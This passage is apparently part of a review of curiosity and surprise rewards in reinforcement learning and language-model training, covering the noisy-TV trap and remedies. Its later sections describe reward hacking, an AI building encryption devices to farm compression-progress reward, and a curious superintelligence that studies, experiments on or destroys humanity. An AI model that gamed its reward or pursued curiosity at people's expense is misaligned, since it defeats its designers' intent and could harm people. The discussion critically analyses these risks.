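where w is a fixed weight. Without the dependence term, the summary could simply copy the outcome. Rebuilding would then always succeed, and the agent would have no reason to explore. With it, the agent has to learn the predictable part of the outcome as a rule, and only the random part can go in the summary. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero everywhere if the networks are able to learn the true rules and random causes.

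They added this reward to BYOL-Explore, an existing agent that seeks prediction errors, and tested it in a small maze. When a useless action covered the view with random pixels, the original agent chose that action endlessly. Random network distillation also explored much less than before. The new agent explored as well as it had without the noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, and with no reward from the game, it found most of the dungeon's rooms, while the original agent hardly explored. But they ran each method only three times.

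### Predicting the model's earlier error

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to rewarding improvement itself. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the agent's model at regular intervals. A separate network, the error model, learns how large an error the previous version of the model typically made for each observation and action. The reward is

reward = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version.

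The agent calculates this reward before it trains on the new observation, so fitting that observation can't increase the reward. If an update halves the error on a learnable screen, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. On static, both terms have the same average once the model has learned all it can, so the average reward is zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero when the information gain is zero. This is only a lower limit, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned much. Also, in the proof the model's error is measured on the data used to fit it, but in practice the method uses new observations. For both reasons, the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

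The simplest experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with no agent choosing what to look at. An image of a zero always led to the same image, while an image of a one led to a random digit from two to nine. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, this took about 400 steps. Until then the rewards for the two kinds differed, so an agent could have been drawn to the random pairs for a while.

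The next experiment used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, they averaged about 1,269, slightly fewer than the best rival's 1,276. It is odd that they explored more with noise, and the difference may just reflect variation between the ten runs.

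In a third experiment, the agent drove a car in a valley. Setting an extra control above zero froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins, and the table gives the share of bins that agents visited with each method.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
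| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage, but the disagreement agent explored more without noise. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring led by six percentage points, but its standard deviation was 14.6 points over five runs, so the lead is uncertain. The noise also took up the agents' time. If the extra control ranged equally far above and below zero, an agent that set it at random would have frozen its car on half of all steps, even if the random numbers didn't attract it.

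The method also did best in four of six comparisons on Atari games, some with added noise and some without. Its score in *Space Invaders* fell by only 3.9% when the agent's idling made random photographs appear. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed more than 40 million. The reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered a new part of the dungeon.

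Ten and colleagues' monster game inspired Hou and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that people monitor their own learning progress. But in that game, the people who expected a test chose the random monsters more than any others. The artificial agent may therefore avoid noise better than the people its designers modelled it on.

### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang compared several rewards in a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell shows 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell has a fixed pattern, and neighbouring cells have shifted versions of the same pattern. In the right half, each visit produces new random pixels. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and moves one cell at a time. Its model predicts the pixels of a cell from the cell's row and column.

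Their own method, Curiosity-Critic, estimates the noise floor with a second network, the critic. After each step, the agent records its error, trains its model on what it saw, and measures the error on the same pixels again. The critic learns to predict this later error from the cell's position. The reward is

reward = error before training − critic's estimate.

A learnable cell should reward the agent for as long as the model's error stays above the estimated floor, but a noisy cell should soon give almost no reward.

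The table shows results after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The error is the model's average error on the learnable half, and the last column gives the share of time agents spent in that half late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, with pixels as input | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
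| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random wandering) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, with position as input | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, with the true noise floor known | 1.74 | 95.3% |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 0.5 × √200, or 7.07. The agents rewarded for raw prediction error therefore ended up predicting the learnable half no better than a model that had never seen it. Curiosity-Critic came close to the version that was given the true floor. It was also faster than the others. Its error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step improvement.

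The time agents spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain their errors. Bhaskara and Wang say that agents rewarded for visiting rare cells learned little because they spread their time over both halves. But those agents spent more time in the learnable half than the random wanderers did, and still finished with more than twice the error. The order of their visits may have mattered. The model trained on each observation only once, so it could have forgotten cells that the agent hadn't seen recently.

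### Why simple improvement lost to wandering

The one-step reward comes closest to rewarding learning progress, yet its agents learned less than agents with no reward. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in the measurement, because a single training step can greatly reduce the error on any cell, learnable or not. They also argue that improvement on a noisy cell averages zero. That would be true if the agent tested its model on fresh pixels, but it tested the model on the pixels it had just trained on, as in the coin example.

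If each training step removes a tenth of the error on the current pixels, a noisy cell with an error of 7.07 gives a reward of about 0.71 on every visit. A learnable cell whose error has fallen to 3 gives only 0.3, so the agent prefers the noise even though it still has a lot to learn on the learnable side. If the reward is instead the error above an accurate noise floor, the learnable cell gives 3 and the noisy cell gives 0.

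In the real grid, the steps weren't this regular, because training on one cell changes the predictions for others. The one-step agents still did much better than those rewarded for raw error. The failure is therefore evidence against a particular way of measuring progress. Learning Progress Monitoring, which tests its model before training on the new observation, doesn't have this fault.

The layout also helped the agents that moved at random, because they started next to the learnable half and no walls blocked their way. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random movement would do far worse in a maze where the agent had to travel a long way to find anything learnable.

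### What random network distillation receives as input

Random network distillation ranked third in that comparison with one input and nearly last with another. When the input was the cell's position, there were only 900 possible inputs, each with a fixed target. The reward for a cell fell as the agent returned to it, so the method worked like an approximate visit counter. The agents divided their time almost equally between the halves, because a position can be new whether or not its pixels are predictable.

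When the predictor's input was pixels, each visit to the noisy half produced one of 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible patterns. The predictor almost never received the same one twice, so its error stayed high enough to keep the agents there. The version that used positions avoided this only because the experimenters had left the noise out of its input. A robot with a camera isn't given a list of positions, so its designers would first have to find a description of the scene that omits the noise.

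### How a reward for learning can still fail

Progress can be hard to detect when errors vary a lot. Suppose the errors on a noisy but partly learnable screen have a standard deviation of 0.3, and training lowers their average by 0.01. The agent then needs about 7,200 observations before the change and 7,200 after for the drop to be twice its standard error. An agent that judges from fewer observations may leave a learnable screen or keep watching a random one.

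Designers can also bring the trap back by removing negative rewards. Bhaskara and Wang set them to zero because they considered them only temporary estimation errors. This is nearly harmless for fair black and white pixels, because a model that predicts 0.5 everywhere makes the same error on every frame. But for the bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the model predicts 0.9, so its error is 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails, with an average of 0.18. If the agent subtracts 0.18, its reward is −0.08 on heads and 0.72 on tails, which averages zero. If the designer changes −0.08 to 0, the average becomes 0.072 per toss, and the agent can collect it forever. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also removed negative rewards in their mazes, though not in the video games.

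Noise whose statistics change causes other problems. If static suddenly becomes fainter and its squared error halves, Learning Progress Monitoring gives a reward of 0.69 per step until the error model adjusts, although the agent has learned nothing. A coin that changes its bias every hundred tosses is harder to deal with, because there is something to learn after each change, even though that knowledge becomes useless at the next one. An observer who starts again after each change gains two to three bits of information per hundred tosses, or 20 to 30 bits over a thousand, compared with about 4 if the bias stayed fixed.

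An agent can also be unable to learn something that another agent could learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues divide a model's expected error into noise from the world, bias from the limits of the model, and variance that more data would reduce. Only the variance is worth seeking out. For Schmidhuber's digit-counter, all the lasting error on the digits of pi is bias. Giving up on such material saves time, but it could be a mistake if the agent could learn it later, after mastering something simpler.

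Curiosity-Critic may be slow to correct such a mistake. Bhaskara and Wang point out that if the critic's estimate is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets the data it needs to improve. If the estimate is too high, the reward is zero, so the agent stays away and the critic gets no new data from that cell. In the grid, agents moved at random 30% of the time, which would sometimes have taken them back. In a large building, random steps might never take them back.

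### Evidence from small worlds

The grid suits Curiosity-Critic better than a larger world might. The critic receives each cell's column, and the column alone determines whether the cell is noisy. It could therefore apply what it learned in one noisy cell to all the others, and its average estimate for the noisy half was within 5% of the true floor by step 400. When Bhaskara and Wang replaced the critic with a table that estimated each cell separately, the final error was still only 1.91, but the agents took 25,300 steps to get below 3. Most real noise doesn't come with a coordinate that identifies it. The method has not yet been tested in video games or on robots.

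Learning Progress Monitoring has passed tests with larger images, but these two methods have not been compared with each other. Each outperforms its rivals in experiments designed by its inventors, and a rival's results can depend on who runs it. For example, noise subtraction explored as well as ordinary curiosity in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' noise-free mazes, but in Hou and colleagues' version of the car task it visited only a third of the bins even without noise.

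In most of these experiments, the noise either had its own location or replaced the whole view, so an agent could avoid it without missing anything. Outside the laboratory, noise often appears alongside something learnable, such as leaves moving behind a person who is speaking. Suppose the leaves add 100 to the squared error and the person adds 1. If the agent halves the part due to the person, Learning Progress Monitoring gives a reward of about 0.005, compared with 0.69 if the leaves weren't there. The leaves could therefore make the agent walk away from the person. The method did well in the maze with the noisy wall, which came closest to testing this, but the wall filled only part of one room.

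## Surprise and curiosity as rewards or goals in current AI

Developers now use surprise as a reward for language models too. For these models, other kinds of randomness can take the place of static. A model can make its own output unpredictable, and a program that searches data for patterns can find ones that arose by chance.

### Rewarding a model for surprising itself

Language models learn to reason partly by trial and error. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes correct solutions more likely. Models often settle early on a narrow range of solutions and stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to prevent this. They first tried rewarding rare kinds of solution, but their method of sorting solutions put most of them into the same few groups. They then rewarded the model for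 being surprised by its own answer:

bonus = average over tokens of −log(probability the model gave to the token it wrote).

The bonus is the average surprisal of the tokens (words and word fragments) a model writes. Surprisal is calculated from the same probabilities the model uses to choose tokens, so on average the bonus equals the entropy of those choices. A model that picked uniformly among 150,000 tokens would write gibberish and average about 17 bits per token. The bonus would reward it for noise it produced itself, much as a noisy television rewards a curious agent for watching.

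Dai and colleagues recognised that the bonus could encourage surprising text of low quality, so they capped it:

total reward = r + w × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus).

Here r is the reward for correctness, κ sets the cap, α scales the bonus, and w is a weight that falls during training. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, κ is 3 and w is 1, then total rewards range from 1 to 1.33 for correct answers and from −1 to −0.67 for wrong ones, so gibberish can't get a higher reward than a correct answer, however surprising it is.

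This cap doesn't turn the reward into a Wundt curve, because the bonus levels off but never falls. The capped bonus resembles Berlyne's reward system without the aversion system. The protection against gibberish comes from the answer checker.

That protection is weaker on problems the model can't solve. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question, subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If two wrong answers both get a reward of −1 and no bonus, the model learns nothing from them. If they get bonuses of 0.1 and 0.3, their rewards are −0.9 and −0.7, which become −1 and +1 after the comparison, so training favours the more surprising wrong answer. The standard method also penalises drifting far from the model's original behaviour, which should limit the damage.

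Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on a four-billion-parameter model. Its average score over four sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. On two years of the AIME, an American school competition, its accuracy rose from about 21% to between 23% and 24%, which is less than one extra correct answer per 30 questions. The bonus also helped keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Without it, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

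The bonus helped only when its weight decreased during training. With a constant weight, the average score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus, and the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. The comparison didn't vary the cap, so it doesn't show how much gibberish the cap prevented.

Dai and colleagues also tried giving the model a bonus where several predictors disagreed about how well a partly written answer would score. Gibberish should lose this bonus once the predictors have learned that it always scores badly. The average disagreement fell steadily during training and was higher on unfamiliar sets of questions. With 16 predictors, the average score was 48.6, compared with 46.5 for the same training method without them.

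### Choosing goals by learning progress

*MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a different use of learning progress. Its language-model agent chooses its own goals by estimating how quickly it is improving at each one. Testing every goal separately would take too long when there are very many, so the agent infers its progress on one goal from its progress on others whose descriptions are related in meaning. Using these estimates to decide what to practise, it mastered every goal in a large set.

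An agent that chooses goals this way has no lasting reason to pursue gibberish or a task decided by chance, because practice won't improve its results. But it could still misjudge its progress. Pooling evidence from related goals should reduce the effect of lucky streaks, but it could also mislead the agent when a learnable task and an impossible one have similar descriptions, such as "predict the next digit of pi" and "predict the next random digit."

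### Surprise as a guide to research

An automated research program has to decide which questions to ask. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose hypotheses about a dataset, write code to test them and use Bayesian surprise to decide what to investigate next.

The search measures the model's belief in a hypothesis by asking it many times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the test results. Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 beforehand. Adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no gives a belief of 9/12, or 0.75. If the model answers yes only once out of 10 afterwards, pooling both rounds with the imaginary answers gives 10/22, or 0.45. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the search counts the hypothesis as a surprise. If the model had answered yes three times afterwards, the belief would have been 0.55, and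 the search would have received no reward. Every surprise earns the same reward whatever its size, so the search has no incentive to look for extreme ones.

A meaningless hypothesis is unlikely to earn this reward, because the program has to turn it into a test whose result changes the model's answers. Chance findings are a greater risk. If a dataset contained only random numbers, 500 tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 25 apparent discoveries. If the model initially rated those hypotheses as unlikely and then changed its answers to match the results, all 25 or so would earn the reward.

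In theory, Bayesian surprise shouldn't reward noise, because an ideal observer would expect some false positives from so many tests. A language model may not account for them. Because the reward measures how far the model's belief moves, the model can be rewarded even when its belief moves away from the truth.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of them to be valid and correctly coded. This shows that the code tested the hypotheses, but a correctly coded test can still find a pattern that wouldn't appear in new data. A simple safeguard would be to set aside part of the data and reward only surprises that recur there. About one of the 25 false discoveries would pass this check.

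False positives probably don't explain most of the surprises, since the model more often went from rating a hypothesis as likely true to rating it as likely false than the reverse. But chance can produce that change too, because a real effect may not show up in a small dataset.

Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, the program found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with postgraduate degrees in science or engineering also found 67% of its surprises surprising. When the search was instead guided by asking the model directly how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, the share was 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively.

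But people didn't find the program's discoveries any more interesting. On average, they rated discoveries guided by Bayesian surprise 0.73 for interest, and the others between 0.73 and 0.76. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" is too subjective to guide a search. The ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that surprise and interest are different.

### Surprises that never wear off

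Another fault of the 2025 program was that it measured the model's initial belief in each hypothesis without giving the model the results of earlier tests. After one test showed that income predicts health, a closely related hypothesis could still count as surprising. A curious agent would have the same problem if its predictor never trained, because it would keep getting rewards for visiting a familiar corridor.

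Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell by 37%, from about 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the extra information also created some new ones. Human experts agreed that earlier findings would have helped them anticipate 30% of the surprises in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

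Correcting the reward changed which hypotheses the program explored but barely changed the number of real surprises it found, because it still chose what to test next at random from a list of candidates. The researchers then made it skip hypotheses that earlier findings had made much more or less believable, prefer candidates unlike those it had tested, and remove duplicates. Together, these changes produced about 31% more real surprises, or 41 more per 500 tests, and removing duplicates contributed most.

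Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may steer the program away from questions that deserve another look. This could make chance findings harder to correct, because once a false discovery is among the earlier findings, a hypothesis that would check it looks unsurprising and the program is less likely to test it.

### Noise-watching as reward hacking

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat the noisy television as a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The agent has a real task, and the curiosity bonus is there to help it find information that will be useful for the task. They define the value of that information as

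value of information = V(state, what the agent has seen) − V(state, nothing seen),

where V is the future task reward that an ideal agent could expect. Exploring an empty part of a maze has a positive value, because the agent then has less left to search. Watching a noisy television has none, since nothing on the screen helps the agent earn more.

Prediction error is a proxy for the value of information. The two tend to agree while the agent is exploring unfamiliar corridors, but a television showing unpredictable images produces high prediction error without providing useful information. Other bonuses can also reward an agent for useless observations. A television with endless new channels would attract an agent rewarded for novelty, and a world full of learnable but useless facts could distract one rewarded for information gain. Penalising surprise can fail as well. A driverless taxi might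 avoid Times Square because the advertisements there are unpredictable, even though they don't endanger traffic.

Their remedy, potential-based shaping, builds on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The designer gives each situation a potential, φ, that measures how desirable it is, and the agent's bonus depends on the change in potential:

bonus = β × φ(next situation) − φ(current situation),

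where β is the discount on future rewards. Suppose that β is 0.95 and that φ is 5 at the television and 1 in the corridor. An agent that walks from the corridor to the television gets 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75. Each further step there gives 0.95 × 5 − 5 = −0.25. If it watches forever, its discounted bonuses add up to −1. If it stays in the corridor forever, it gets −0.05 per step, which also adds up to −1.

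The totals match because each potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted at the next step. After discounting, the two cancel, leaving only the starting potential. The bonus can encourage the agent to try the television, but it can't make watching it the better long-term plan.

A potential can also depend on everything the agent has seen. In one of Lidayan and colleagues' experiments, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, and the potential φ was the number of different levers the agent had tried. This number never falls and can't exceed 100, so the incentive to try new levers eventually runs out. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the right one. When the bonus instead rewarded variety in the agent's last ten choices, the agent kept leaving the right lever to pull others.

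They also converted the curiosity reward that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017 into a bonus with two parts. One part used the errors of a fixed model as the potential of each place. The other used the best accuracy that the agent's own model had reached so far on a fixed set of observations. Because static can't keep raising that accuracy, the agent can't keep earning rewards by watching it.

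They tested this version in a row of eight locations, with a television near the start and the task's reward at the far end. With the original curiosity reward at a high enough weight, the agent watched television and earned almost nothing from the task. With the converted reward, it reached the far end sooner than an agent with no curiosity reward. But they had set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the row that contained the task's reward, which steered the agent toward it. The test confirms that the converted reward removes the trap, but doesn't fairly measure how well it guides exploration.

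Fading the bonus, as Dai and colleagues did, also removes the incentive eventually, but only because the designer switches the bonus off. Both solutions assume that the agent has a real task and that curiosity is a means to it. If curiosity is the goal, the agent has no other reward to return to.

### Encrypted data and endless progress

Schmidhuber has argued for making curiosity the goal of an AI. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he proposed that the best and most moral goal was to keep improving its compression of what it observes. He expected such an AI to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, objected from the audience that it would instead build devices that encrypted very regular data with random keys and then revealed the keys.

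Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like noise to an agent that can't break the code, so storing it takes a million bits. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with the key and a short instruction to encrypt a million zeros. If the key and instruction take 1,000 bits, the agent has made 999,000 bits of compression progress. The device can then choose a new key and start again.

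The trick still works when it is repeated. After a thousand rounds, the agent knows that the next block will also be encrypted zeros, but it can't compress the block until it has the key. It can't discard the block either, because agents in Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) store all the data they observe, which the paper calls "holy".

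The noise-resistant rewards in the previous section wouldn't solve this problem, because the encrypted zeros do become easier to compress. The devices are like the red boxes of easy patterns in Schmidhuber's 2010 survey, except that the agent can make any number of them.

The exploit depends on the agent's limited computing power. A compressor with unlimited time could try every key and find the short description at once, so revealing the key would give it almost no progress. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) accounts for time limits by using the shortest description that can be found within a given running time. It counts a new object as interesting if the object is likely to lead to shorter descriptions of what the agent has already stored. A key to old encrypted data fits that definition.

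Herrmann and Schmidhuber want to predict which material is worth studying before an AI studies it. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments with three simple kinds of computer program supported this. An AI using that rule would give up on static, but it might never give up on a machine that reveals a key every few minutes, because the last breakthrough would always be recent.

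Potential-based shaping shows where the extra reward comes from. Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded when its record gets shorter but isn't penalized when new data makes the record longer. If φ were minus the length of the record, the agent would lose a million bits of reward when the encrypted block arrived and get 999,000 back with the key, for a net loss of 1,000. That would end the exploit, but the agent would then avoid all new data and prefer to sit in the dark. Measuring progress on a fixed collection of data avoids both problems but limits how much there is to learn.

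Yudkowsky's objection doesn't show that compression progress is a bad description of human curiosity, because people have limited time, other needs and no way to build such a machine into their lives. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) drew the narrower conclusion, which he credited to Rayhawk, that some things that count as interesting under Schmidhuber's definition don't interest people. He added that people also like rewards that don't satisfy them too soon, often more than they like compression progress.

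### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk made a more hopeful argument about curiosity when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes his proposal to make AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". Musk expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because a world with people is more interesting than one without. His example was that Earth is much more interesting than Mars.

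Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. If an AI finds people interesting, it has a reason to study them, but that is not a reason to leave them free or unharmed. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* gives the example of an AI curious about the effects of different methods of torture.

Musk's comparison also covers only two options, keeping the Earth as it is or making it like Mars. An AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future would have many others. His argument works only if people are more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same resources, and whether they are depends on how the AI measures interest.

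| What the AI finds interesting | What could compete with people |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | Random-number generators |
| Moderate surprise | Noise at the preferred level |
| Novelty | Endless new arrangements of anything |
| Compression progress | Encrypted data followed by the keys |
| Learning about the world as it already is | Other parts of nature, once people become predictable |

People produce far less surprisal than static does. Someone who types five characters a second, each carrying one bit, produces 5 bits of surprisal per second, while a single frame of the static described earlier carries 10,000 bits.

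Musk's argument is strongest if the AI wants to understand the world as it is and gets no credit for puzzles it makes itself. Humanity is the only civilisation we know of, so destroying it would destroy evidence the AI couldn't recover. Such an AI might leave people alone for the same reason a biologist leaves a rare habitat undisturbed. But it might also decide that detailed records were enough, or that it would learn more from experiments than from watching. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI devoted to truth above everything else would be deadly, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

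Developers would also have to make the AI curious in the intended sense, which is about as hard as giving it human values directly, according to *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*. A curiosity bonus during training doesn't achieve this by itself. Dai and colleagues used one to make a model try more solutions, and the model became somewhat better at mathematics. Nothing in their tests suggests that it went on seeking surprise for its own sake.
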